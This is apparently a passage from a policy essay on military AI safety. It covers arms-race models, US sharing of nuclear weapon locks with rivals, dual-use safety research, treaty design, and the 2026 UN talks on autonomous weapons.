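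The models of Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues measure preferences in almost the same way, although Roussel and colleagues present theirs as a departure because it allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing. Both depend on how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse disaster is than winning. Armstrong and colleagues call this ratio enmity, and in the terms of Roussel and colleagues it is *W* ÷ (1 + *C*). If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and the harm from a catastrophe is 9 (*C* = 9), enmity is only 0.1. Two teams that do not know their capabilities would then choose complete safety in the Armstrong model too, unless skill hardly mattered (*µ* below 0.2). A pessimist and an optimist could therefore accept the same mathematics and disagree only about how bad it would be to lose.

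In Tan's model, unlike the others, a worse catastrophe does not encourage restraint, because one player's restraint does not make the catastrophe any less likely. If a state could lower the risk by testing for longer, or persuade its rival to wait by waiting itself, the severity of the catastrophe would affect its decision.

For most military AI, the prize for winning a race is probably modest. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states developing a new fighter jet or tank are unlikely to cut many corners, even against a bitter rival, because coming second is only slightly worse than coming first. Better software for logistics or for finding targets seems similar, since a state that gets it a year late loses an advantage but not its independence. Racing should therefore do less to reduce safety, and safety problems will come more from the ordinary burdens of being careful and from harm that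 falls on foreigners.

The models give more reason for alarm about a system that could bring lasting dominance. Nobody knows whether such a system is possible, but in 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". If governments on both sides believe this, they have reason to race even if it is false.

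## Will rivals share safety technology with each other?

Precautions slow down a state in an arms race, partly because it has to work out which ones to take. A rival that has already done this work could share its methods. It would have a selfish reason to do so, since an accidental nuclear launch or an AI system that nobody can control might harm it as badly as the state responsible. Safety knowledge is non-rival, so a state that shares its methods can keep using them.

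The donor may lose in other ways. Let *r* be the amount by which the gift lowers the yearly chance of an accident, *L* the donor's loss if the accident happens, *S* the harm from whatever else the rival learns, and *P* the political cost at home. A state gains by sharing if

*r × L > S + P*

Suppose an accident would do the donor 10,000 units of harm, and a better lock on the rival's weapons would make one less likely by a tenth of a percentage point. The donor's expected benefit, on the left side, is then 10. If explaining the lock does the donor 1 unit of harm through lost secrets (*S*) and 2 through criticism at home, it should share. If the explanation reveals so much about its own weapons that *S* is 15, it will keep quiet, even if other countries would benefit by far more than 15. The history of nuclear weapons includes examples of both outcomes.

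### How to lock a nuclear weapon

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It protects against thieves and against officers who might start a war without orders. The first PALs, which the United States began fitting in the early 1960s, were electromechanical combination locks. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead and can disable it after too many wrong guesses.

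An *environmental sensing device* interrupts the arming circuit until its sensors detect the conditions the weapon would meet on its way to a target, such as the acceleration of a launch followed by free fall. A warhead on a lorry never meets those conditions, so it should stay unarmed even if a fire sends stray current through its wires.

A combination lock is much easier to explain than one of these sensors. A state that hears of the lock can build its own. A sensor has to suit the flight of a particular missile, and an advanced PAL has to block the firing circuit in a way that a skilled thief can't bypass. Explaining either device fully would also reveal a good deal about the weapon.

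### Four American decisions

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) compares four cases to examine why the United States shared safety technology with some nuclear states and withheld it from others.

| Case | Technology | Ties between weapons scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union, 1961–63** | Basic | Few | Shared |
| **China, 1990–99** | Complex | Growing, but closely supervised | Withheld |
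| **Pakistan, 1998–2003** | Complex | Very few | Withheld |
| **Russia, 1994–2007** | Complex | Close | Shared |

The United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union during a period that included the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the two countries trusted each other very little. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, follow Ding in giving two reasons. Both sides clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

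China's weapons scientists wanted permissive action links (PALs) too. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought their request to Washington after visiting China's nuclear test site in 1982. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibited such help. That argument looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance covers countries without nuclear weapons. China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition.

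Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried again in the 1990s. In 1994 he and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that China seemed to have designed its warheads for reliability and to depend on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked *one-point safety*, the property that setting off the conventional explosive at any single point causes no significant nuclear blast. Chinese scientists were interested in working with the Americans on weapon safety, but the State Department limited the exchange to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. The programme collapsed in 1999, after a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

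Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that extremists might seize one. The United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but did not give it permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. Pakistan, for its part, worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons.

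American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of nuclear warheads, which became known as the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange. It allowed weapons designers from opposite sides of the Cold War to discuss how to prevent accidents, as long as they didn't discuss classified designs.

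### Why simple methods travel more easily

Ding's explanation starts with *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and can't fully write down. A drawing of an advanced safety device may not much help engineers who have never built one. They need to work with people who have, watch tests and ask questions. The donor's engineers may reveal more than they intended when they answer.

The other obstacle is that complex safety features are hard to separate from the rest of the weapon. One-point safety depends on how the explosive surrounds the nuclear core, so nobody can explain how to achieve it without discussing warhead design. The recipient must also describe its own weapons to get useful advice. Complexity therefore raises *S*, the harm from what a rival learns. It also lowers *r* if the donor sends only documents, because the rival may not be able to use them. Experts who already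 know and trust each other can manage both problems better because they have some idea of what they can safely discuss.

Another comparison in Hecker's account supports Ding. The United States withheld warhead safety technology from China but shared methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. The two countries demonstrated a complete system for this in Beijing in June 1998. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. This fits Ding's argument, because a better fence or a device for measuring plutonium reveals little about a warhead. But the help was also easier to defend in Washington because the partners were mostly civilian institutes.

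### Other explanations for the same cases

A government may withhold safety technology because it fears *proliferation*, the spread of nuclear weapons. A new nuclear state might build more weapons if they were safer, and helping it might look like a reward for having built any. This fear could explain the refusal to help Pakistan. It could also explain the refusal to help China, because Hecker reports that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. There was less to fear from helping Moscow because it already had a huge arsenal.

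Fear of political backlash explains the difference less well. Helping Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis would have looked worse to most American voters than helping Beijing in the 1990s, yet the United States helped Moscow. Still, there is direct evidence that politics mattered in the Chinese case. When American officials tried to revive the laboratory exchange after 2003, China asked them to state in writing that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The obstacle was the reputation that the Cox Report had given the programme, not a risk of revealing secrets.

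Hecker championed the exchange, so he may overstate the role of politics in its failure. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons development. The fear of losing secrets was therefore reasonable, though the panel also urged the government to consider how scientific contacts might improve safety. Hecker also writes that Los Alamos hoped to build trust through less sensitive work before turning to warhead safety, an approach that follows from Ding's theory.

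Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. All four also fit a simpler rule, that the United States shared with Moscow and with nobody else. It may have done so partly because the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had enough weapons to destroy the United States, so *L* was largest there. Moscow also had less to learn. By the 1990s the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45, and Hecker recalls that Americans and Russians worked together as peers. The cases also don't include a simple method that the United States withheld, which would have counted against Ding's theory. They show that complexity can prevent sharing, but not that it usually matters more than politics or fear of proliferation.

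It is also unclear how much earlier contact helps. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from Ding's cases that a lack of prior engagement impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. But Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and American weapons experts toured China's test site in 1990. By 1994 the scientists knew one another quite well, but they lacked their governments' permission to talk about warheads.

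Refusing to share a safety method may not keep it from a rival for long. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. They could not confirm this, but it would make sense for a best-effort good, because one willing supplier is enough. If so, the United States would have given up a chance to influence Chinese weapon safety and gained little by refusing.

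### Do safer weapons encourage more dangerous behaviour?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to seat belts and other compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. He estimated that the equipment saved people inside cars, but that additional accidents and pedestrian deaths cancelled out the gain. Most later research has found that seat belts save lives overall, so this effect, called *risk compensation*, probably offsets only part of the benefit. Even partial compensation can put pedestrians at greater risk, because the driver's belt doesn't protect them.

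The political scientist Peter Feaver made a similar point about nuclear weapons. A government without PAL locks may keep its warheads in storage, perhaps in pieces, because an assembled warhead near the front would be too easy to steal or misuse. With the locks, it can keep warheads locked but ready to fire. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that Pakistan would do this and that the overall risk would rise.

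Suppose a lock removes 80 per cent of the yearly risk from each ready warhead, and a state had 10 warheads ready before it got the locks. If it now keeps 30 ready, the total risk falls to 60 per cent of what it was. If it keeps 50 ready, the risk is unchanged, and if it keeps 100 ready, the risk doubles.

This calculation covers only the dangers that a lock can prevent. A PAL does not help if a leader enters the code because of a false alarm, and a warhead that is ready to fire leaves less time to discover the mistake. But a state that fears a surprise attack may spread out its weapons and keep them ready with or without locks, in which case the locks make everyone safer. A donor should therefore consider what the recipient would do without the technology before refusing to share it. The fears about Pakistan were a prediction that nobody can check, because the United States did not provide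 the PALs.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

In October 1994 Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker's delegation that they wanted a few more nuclear tests to make their warheads safer. That same week, China tested the principles of a new generation of warheads, which later allowed it to put several on one missile. Another test in the series, in July 1996, demonstrated explosives that are less likely to go off by accident. The tests served both safety and weapons development, so an outsider who helped with one might have helped with the other.

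Much AI safety research has the same problem. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is an important example. People choose the better of two answers from a language model, and the developer uses many such choices to train a second model that scores answers by predicting what people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This can teach a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which makes it much more useful for other tasks. RAND points out that the method works equally well for instilling American values or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party.

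RLHF is public and developers in both countries use it, so they no longer have to decide whether to share it. The same question will come up with newer methods. RAND gives the example of a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train a model to attack better. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who can't buy enough advanced chips. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators need ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step" is a simple example.

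Chinese researchers would probably make most of these discoveries on their own eventually. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument is strongest for methods that greatly increase capability. If a method mainly prevents accidents, the delay also leaves the rival's systems less safe for those months.

### Which research is safest to share?

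Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help the rival catch up. It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid that researchers need to know about when they study cyberattacks. And it could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by putting a *backdoor*, or secret means of access, in software that both sides use. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of research on each risk.

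| Area of research | More capable AI everywhere | Helping the rival catch up | Exposing other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Shared protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

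*Verification* means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. It scores well because confirming a claim does not usually improve the system, and both sides can agree beforehand on what to check. The main dangers are that inspectors learn about a data centre's equipment or security, and that one side builds a backdoor into the verification tools to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

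Rivals also have a reason to develop such tools together, because a check that only one side trusts has little use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives a Cold War example. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions, so that each could tell whether the other was keeping to a 1974 treaty.

*Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as when to test a model or what to report after an accident. They receive the lowest rating for every risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that countries and companies sometimes use standards to favour their own products.

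*Infrastructure* includes computers and software for safety research. Sharing it is riskier because people can use a large computing cluster for almost anything, though sharing may also make misuse easier to notice. *Evaluations* test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Sharing tests for false or biased answers reveals little sensitive information, but tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks require knowledge that governments want to protect.

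The ratings are expert judgements of the risks of cooperation in each area, and Bucknall and colleagues did not estimate the benefits. This omission matters most for protocols, which are safe to share largely because they contain so little new knowledge. A shared procedure will not help much if a rival's systems are dangerous because its engineers do not know how to make them safer. It will help more if the engineers know what to do but their commanders have not required it.

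RAND is more cautious than Bucknall and colleagues. It thinks the United States may do better to avoid technical exchanges with China and instead discuss subjects such as risk-management procedures and incident reporting. The United States could also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of the Chinese AI regulations that existed in January 2025 required some form of it. RAND's main reason for caution is that many safety methods could also help China build more capable AI. It also worries about risk compensation. If American methods made Chinese AI slightly more dependable, China might put it into military systems, where it could still fail and start a crisis.

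But you can't reliably judge whether a subject is safe to share by whether it is technical. The United States explained the basic PAL, a piece of technology, to its main enemy. An incident report is only paperwork, but a truthful report on why a drone attacked the wrong ship could show an enemy how to fool the next drone. Ding's distinction is more useful because it is based on how much someone has to reveal about the rest of the system to explain the safeguard.

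### What would a PAL for AI look like?

Some researchers have proposed "Permissive Action Links for AI". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, draws on Ding to argue that the prospects for sharing these links depend on their complexity and on how much the two sides trust each other. The table applies these two criteria to several safeguards for military systems.

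| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What a state could explain | What it would keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coded permission to fire** | Use by thieves, hackers or rogue officers | Almost all of it | The codes |
| **Limits on place and time** | Attacks outside the planned area or after the mission | The principle and basic design | The actual limits and how the weapon navigates |
| **Two independent sensors before an attack warning** | False alarms in nuclear command | The rule | What the sensors can and cannot detect |
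| **Protection of model weights** | Theft of an AI model | General standards | The defences at a particular site |
| **Tests of target recognition** | Attacks on the wrong people or objects | Much of the method | Test images and results |
| **Controls built into AI chips** | Breaches of an agreed limit on computing | The design, if it is public from the start | Details of each state's other hardware |
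| **Training that makes a model more dependable** | Errors of judgement | Little, unless it is already public | Most of the method |

Coded permission is the closest match to the original permissive action link (PAL). A drone could be built to fire only if it received a command with a valid digital signature, a standard way to prove who sent a message. The mathematics is public, so one state could describe the system to another and each could choose its own codes. If jamming might block the radio signal, an operator could enter the code before take-off, but would then give up control over the later decision to attack.

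A lock of this kind would not have prevented the loss of the British Tornado in 2003 or the strike on the school in Minab. Soldiers authorised the shot that downed the Tornado, and there is no sign that the Minab strike was unauthorised. PALs stop unauthorised people from using weapons, but many dangers of military AI come from mistakes by authorised people and systems.

Limits on where and when a weapon can operate address some of those mistakes, and resemble an environmental sensing device. A drone might arm itself only inside a certain area of sea and switch itself off after two hours. A state could easily explain these limits, but an enemy who knew the boundaries could stay outside them, and one who knew how the drone found its position could send it false signals.

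For nuclear warning, the simplest idea is to require two kinds of sensor to agree, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a launch and a radar that tracks the missile. A fault in one AI program would then be less likely to cause a false alarm, as long as the same program did not interpret data from both. States could recommend this rule to each other without describing their satellites, but they have hardly begun to discuss such details. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the major nuclear powers are not holding active talks on how to implement the principle of human control.

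A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights, as countries already do for encryption, while each keeps its own defences secret. A state that hopes to steal its rival's weights will be less willing to help develop these standards.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips that could enforce agreed limits and confirm that a state had kept to them, without revealing what else it was doing. These devices would be far more complex than a combination lock. A government might also suspect that chips supplied by a rival contained a way to switch off its computers, as Pakistan might have suspected of American PALs. Developing the design openly would help, but each side would still need to check that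 the chips it received matched the design.

The most valuable safeguard would be an AI system that makes fewer mistakes, but it is also the hardest to share. Methods that help a model recognise an ambulance are likely to help it recognise a tank, so sharing them would probably also improve a rival's weapons.

### Exchanges in 2025 and 2026

No government is publicly known to have given a rival a safeguard for military AI in 2025 or 2026. The closest the United States and China have come is a planned channel for warnings about AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported the proposal on 21 September, amid accusations of AI theft that recall the Cox Report. Days later, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to set up the channel, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). But *Before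 the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' meeting that month ended without a formal agreement on AI.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He said the two governments would also discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment. Those talks could lead to real sharing if the governments exchange working tests, but will be closer to what RAND recommended if they only describe their procedures. The governments would use the channel itself to report accidents, whereas a PAL helps prevent them.

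Expectations for such cooperation are low. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in May that talks on military AI could at best help to prevent crises and keep them from turning into war, and it did not expect the United States and China to work together (CNAS, 2026). Even earlier cooperation on guarding nuclear materials has lost official support. In July the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and two Chinese partners held an unofficial meeting at the nuclear security centre near Beijing that the two governments opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026) says that strategic competition has "derailed official engagement" on the subject.

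Former American officials make a more self-interested case for safety talks in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They argue that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Hecker similarly claims that the laboratory visits of the 1990s gave Americans an unprecedented view of China's weapons programme. This benefit may persuade a reluctant donor to take part, but it also gives the other side a reason to disclose less.

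Scientists share far more than governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that China became the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017 and remained so through 2022, although most American papers had no foreign co-author. Once researchers publish a method, engineers in a rival's armed forces can read it without any official having to approve the transfer. But a government would have to decide to release safeguards that its armed forces develop in secret.

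## What should a treaty on military AI ask of states?

A government can share a safeguard on its own. Giving up a weapon is harder, because a state usually wants its rivals to give it up too, which takes a treaty. No court or police force can make a state join a treaty or obey it. Scott Barrett therefore studied which treaties are *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member prefers to keep its promise, given what the others will do if it leaves or cheats.

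### Why some states stay outside

In the earlier example of ten states, a unit of safety costs 1 to the state that buys it and is worth 0.3 to each of the ten, so no state buys one alone. Some of them could sign a treaty that requires each member to buy one unit, as long as the members do better that way than with no treaty. Three members would each get 0.9 and pay 1, so they would not go ahead. Four would each get 1.2 and pay 1, a gain of 0.2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop buying and the leaver would lose its 0.2 gain, so all four stay.

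A fifth state would gain 0.5 by joining (5 × 0.3 − 1), but if it stays outside, the four go on buying without it and it gets 1.2 for nothing. The other five outsiders reason the same way, so six states free-ride on four. Together the ten states gain 8, compared with 20 if all had joined.

Barrett also found that treaties tend to attract the most members when there is the least to gain from cooperating. The table repeats the calculation for different values of a unit of safety.

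| Worth of a unit to each state | Members | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all ten joined | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.11** | 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| **0.15** | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 70% |
| **0.3** | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| **0.6** | 2 | 10 | 50 | 20% |

When a unit is worth more, fewer members are needed to make buying it worthwhile, so the treaty can survive with more states outside it. Every state is needed when a unit is worth only 0.11, but then they have very little to gain. A long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that a treaty has changed what states do.

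Unlike the states in this example, real governments deal with each other for decades, care about their reputations and can link one agreement to another. Treaty designers have used some of these differences to bring in states that would otherwise stay out.

### Thresholds, trade and clubs

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have ratified them. If the treaty in the example required all ten, each state would gain 2 by joining and nothing by refusing, so all ten would join if they expected the requirement to hold. But if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine could each gain 1.7 by going ahead anyway, and the holdout would then gain 2.7. A state that expects the others to go ahead without it has a reason to hold out.

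A high threshold also gives a veto to any state that does not want the treaty at all. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and some of them still have not.

Trade restrictions can also persuade states to join a treaty. Once the treaty in the example is running, a state gains 0.7 by staying outside, so a larger penalty would make it join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars members from trading in those chemicals with non-members. Suppose each member's boycott lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1. With four members the penalty is 0.4, which is too small to make outsiders join, but with eight it is 0.8, and the last two states join.

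A boycott like this works only after enough states have signed, so it helps to set a threshold for the treaty to take effect. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications, from states that together used two-thirds of the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, partly because of the boycott, but also because a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs and industry found substitutes.

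The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" in 2015, whose members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, small tariffs were enough to keep a large group of countries in the club and cut emissions substantially.

Trade measures have helped a weapons treaty at least once. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. American chemical companies supported ratification by the United States in 1997 because they stood to lose exports if the country stayed out. They had this interest because the chemicals also have civilian uses. AI chips and models do too, and their civilian uses far exceed the military ones.

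Clubs look more useful for bringing in states that buy weapons than for bringing in the main military powers. A refusal to sell drones does little harm to a state that builds its own. A general tariff would hurt, but a group led by Austria and New Zealand could not close its markets to the United States and China without hurting itself more. The benefits outsiders would most want from a club, such as advanced chips and models, come largely from those same two countries, which are the hardest to persuade. If the United States and China agreed on a rule, they could use access to chips and models to spread it.

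Weapons also differ from the ten-state example because it matters which states join. In the example, any four states are enough, because each unit of safety is worth the same whoever provides it. But Finland gains little from New Zealand's promise not to use a weapon if Russia keeps the weapon. A threshold for an arms treaty should therefore name particular rivals or count military weight, as the Montreal Protocol counted consumption. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States accounted for about 37 per cent of world military spending in 2024. A treaty that required members with two-thirds of world military spending could not have taken effect that year without the United States.

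### Matching the promise to the good

The parts of military AI safety that protect other states call for different promises.

| Goal | Kind of good | What to put in the treaty | Why a state would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No use of certain autonomous weapons** | Mutual restraint | A clear ban that binds rivals at the same time | Rivals could respond in kind, and it would lose standing |
| **Human decisions on nuclear use** | Mutual restraint | A promise by all nine nuclear-armed states | Leaders have little wish to hand over the decision |
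| **Protection of models and weapons from theft** | Weakest link | Minimum standards, with aid for states that cannot meet them | It is exposed to the same thieves |
| **Signals for uncrewed ships and aircraft** | Coordination | One common text | A different signal would be useless |

Restraint is the only one of these that needs much enforcement, and enforcement depends on whether rivals can detect cheating. A treaty that attached inspections to radio signals would deter navies that would otherwise be willing to use the signals. Writing a ban as loosely as a technical standard would be the opposite mistake, because a state could sign it without changing its behavior.

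When everyone's safety depends on the state with the weakest safeguards, helping that state usually works better than penalizing it, but donors will not want to improve a possible enemy's weapons. They could pay for secure storage or for training the lawyers who review new weapons, since neither improves the weapons' performance.

### A ban, a rule on human control or a framework

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict and those that target people. It wants limits on other autonomous weapons. The ban on unpredictable weapons should need little enforcement, because commanders don't want such weapons anyway. States would give up more by accepting the ban on targeting people, especially if their armies are short of soldiers.

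Bans have the advantage that other states can recognise a violation, at least when the weapon is distinctive. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people, and they did so before any army used them regularly. The agreement now has 111 member states. But few armies had planned to rely on blinding lasers, whereas several are already buying drones that can find their own targets.

A rule that people must keep control of attacks would cover many more weapons, but states could also disagree more about what it requires. An army could say that an operator who approved 50 attacks in an hour was in control. Such wording can be interpreted broadly, as the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has shown. States may all sign a rule of this kind because each can interpret it as allowing what it already does. To change what states do, the treaty would have to specify what the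 operator must know about the target, how long the weapon may operate and whether someone must be able to stop it.

States could also begin with a *framework convention*, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes one for AI as a whole. It would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks and make decisions about AI legitimate. The paper lists military AI as a possible subject for a protocol, but proposes starting with public safety and security.

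Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a safety protocol that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop systems that threatened humanity until there were adequate safeguards. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it must eventually apply to every country. Universal adoption is the right aim for a weakest-link good, but Barrett's theory predicts that it will be hard to expand from the core group to every country. The joint laboratory might help if it gave members something they could not get elsewhere.

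Framework conventions have a mixed record. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer contained few duties when states signed it in 1985, but the Montreal Protocol followed only two years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which limited rich countries' emissions, but the United States never ratified the protocol. A framework gives states a place to negotiate and a way to add rules as technology changes, but it does not make an unwilling state accept those rules.

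### The road to Geneva

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties, already covers autonomous weapons. It has a separate protocol for each type of weapon, including one on blinding lasers, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop them from starting negotiations.

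CCW meetings have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draw up the elements of a possible agreement by 2026. In early September 2026 the group agreed on a text, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes weapons when the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents. States should limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against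 biased data and operators who trust machines too much.

The definition, like the one in the Pentagon's directive, leaves out systems such as Maven that only recommend targets. The ICRC complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of the laws of war, without agreeing on what to prohibit. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text. A ban can therefore fail when decisions require consensus, even if most armies would give up little by accepting it.

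On 29 October the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York, passed a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. It needed only a majority and passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reported. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, gives the same number in favour.

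The Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in December 2023, had passed by 152 votes to 4 with American support. But it requested little more than a report on states' views, so the United States may have changed its vote because the later resolution requested more, as well as because of the change of president. No General Assembly resolution obliges the CCW's parties to negotiate. The votes measure governments' opinions, and a country with no army counts as much as one with a large drone industry.

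### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their seventh review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. He asked delegates in a video message for binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Midway through the week, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

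Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They argued that the remaining disagreements should be dealt with in the negotiations and were no longer a reason to delay them. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. That is far fewer than the 163 that voted for the resolution in New York, probably because some governments will accept negotiations but will not commit to binding rules.

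The United States wanted a non-binding text. In a paper dated 4 November, it argued that states could apply such a text at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed five more years of work. The point about revision is fair, since a treaty that defines today's technology may soon be out of date. It is less persuasive as a reason to avoid binding rules altogether, because states can amend the CCW's protocols and have done so before.

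Russia maintained that the existing laws of war apply to these weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR, describes how Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates held informal talks instead, and never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

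China stood between the two camps. In 2018 it told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would not cover most armed drones. To meet the definition, a weapon had to be impossible to stop once it had started, among other conditions. China's abstention in October left it free to side with either camp.

European states were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany spoke of an "international instrument", which can be binding or non-binding. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had joined the United States in resisting binding rules.

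Negotiators announced a deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Stanciuc reports that several supporters of a treaty had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The table compares the decision with the proposals, as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
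| **Seven states led by Austria and others** | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| **Proposal in the conference papers** | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| **Final decision** | A text whose legal status remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

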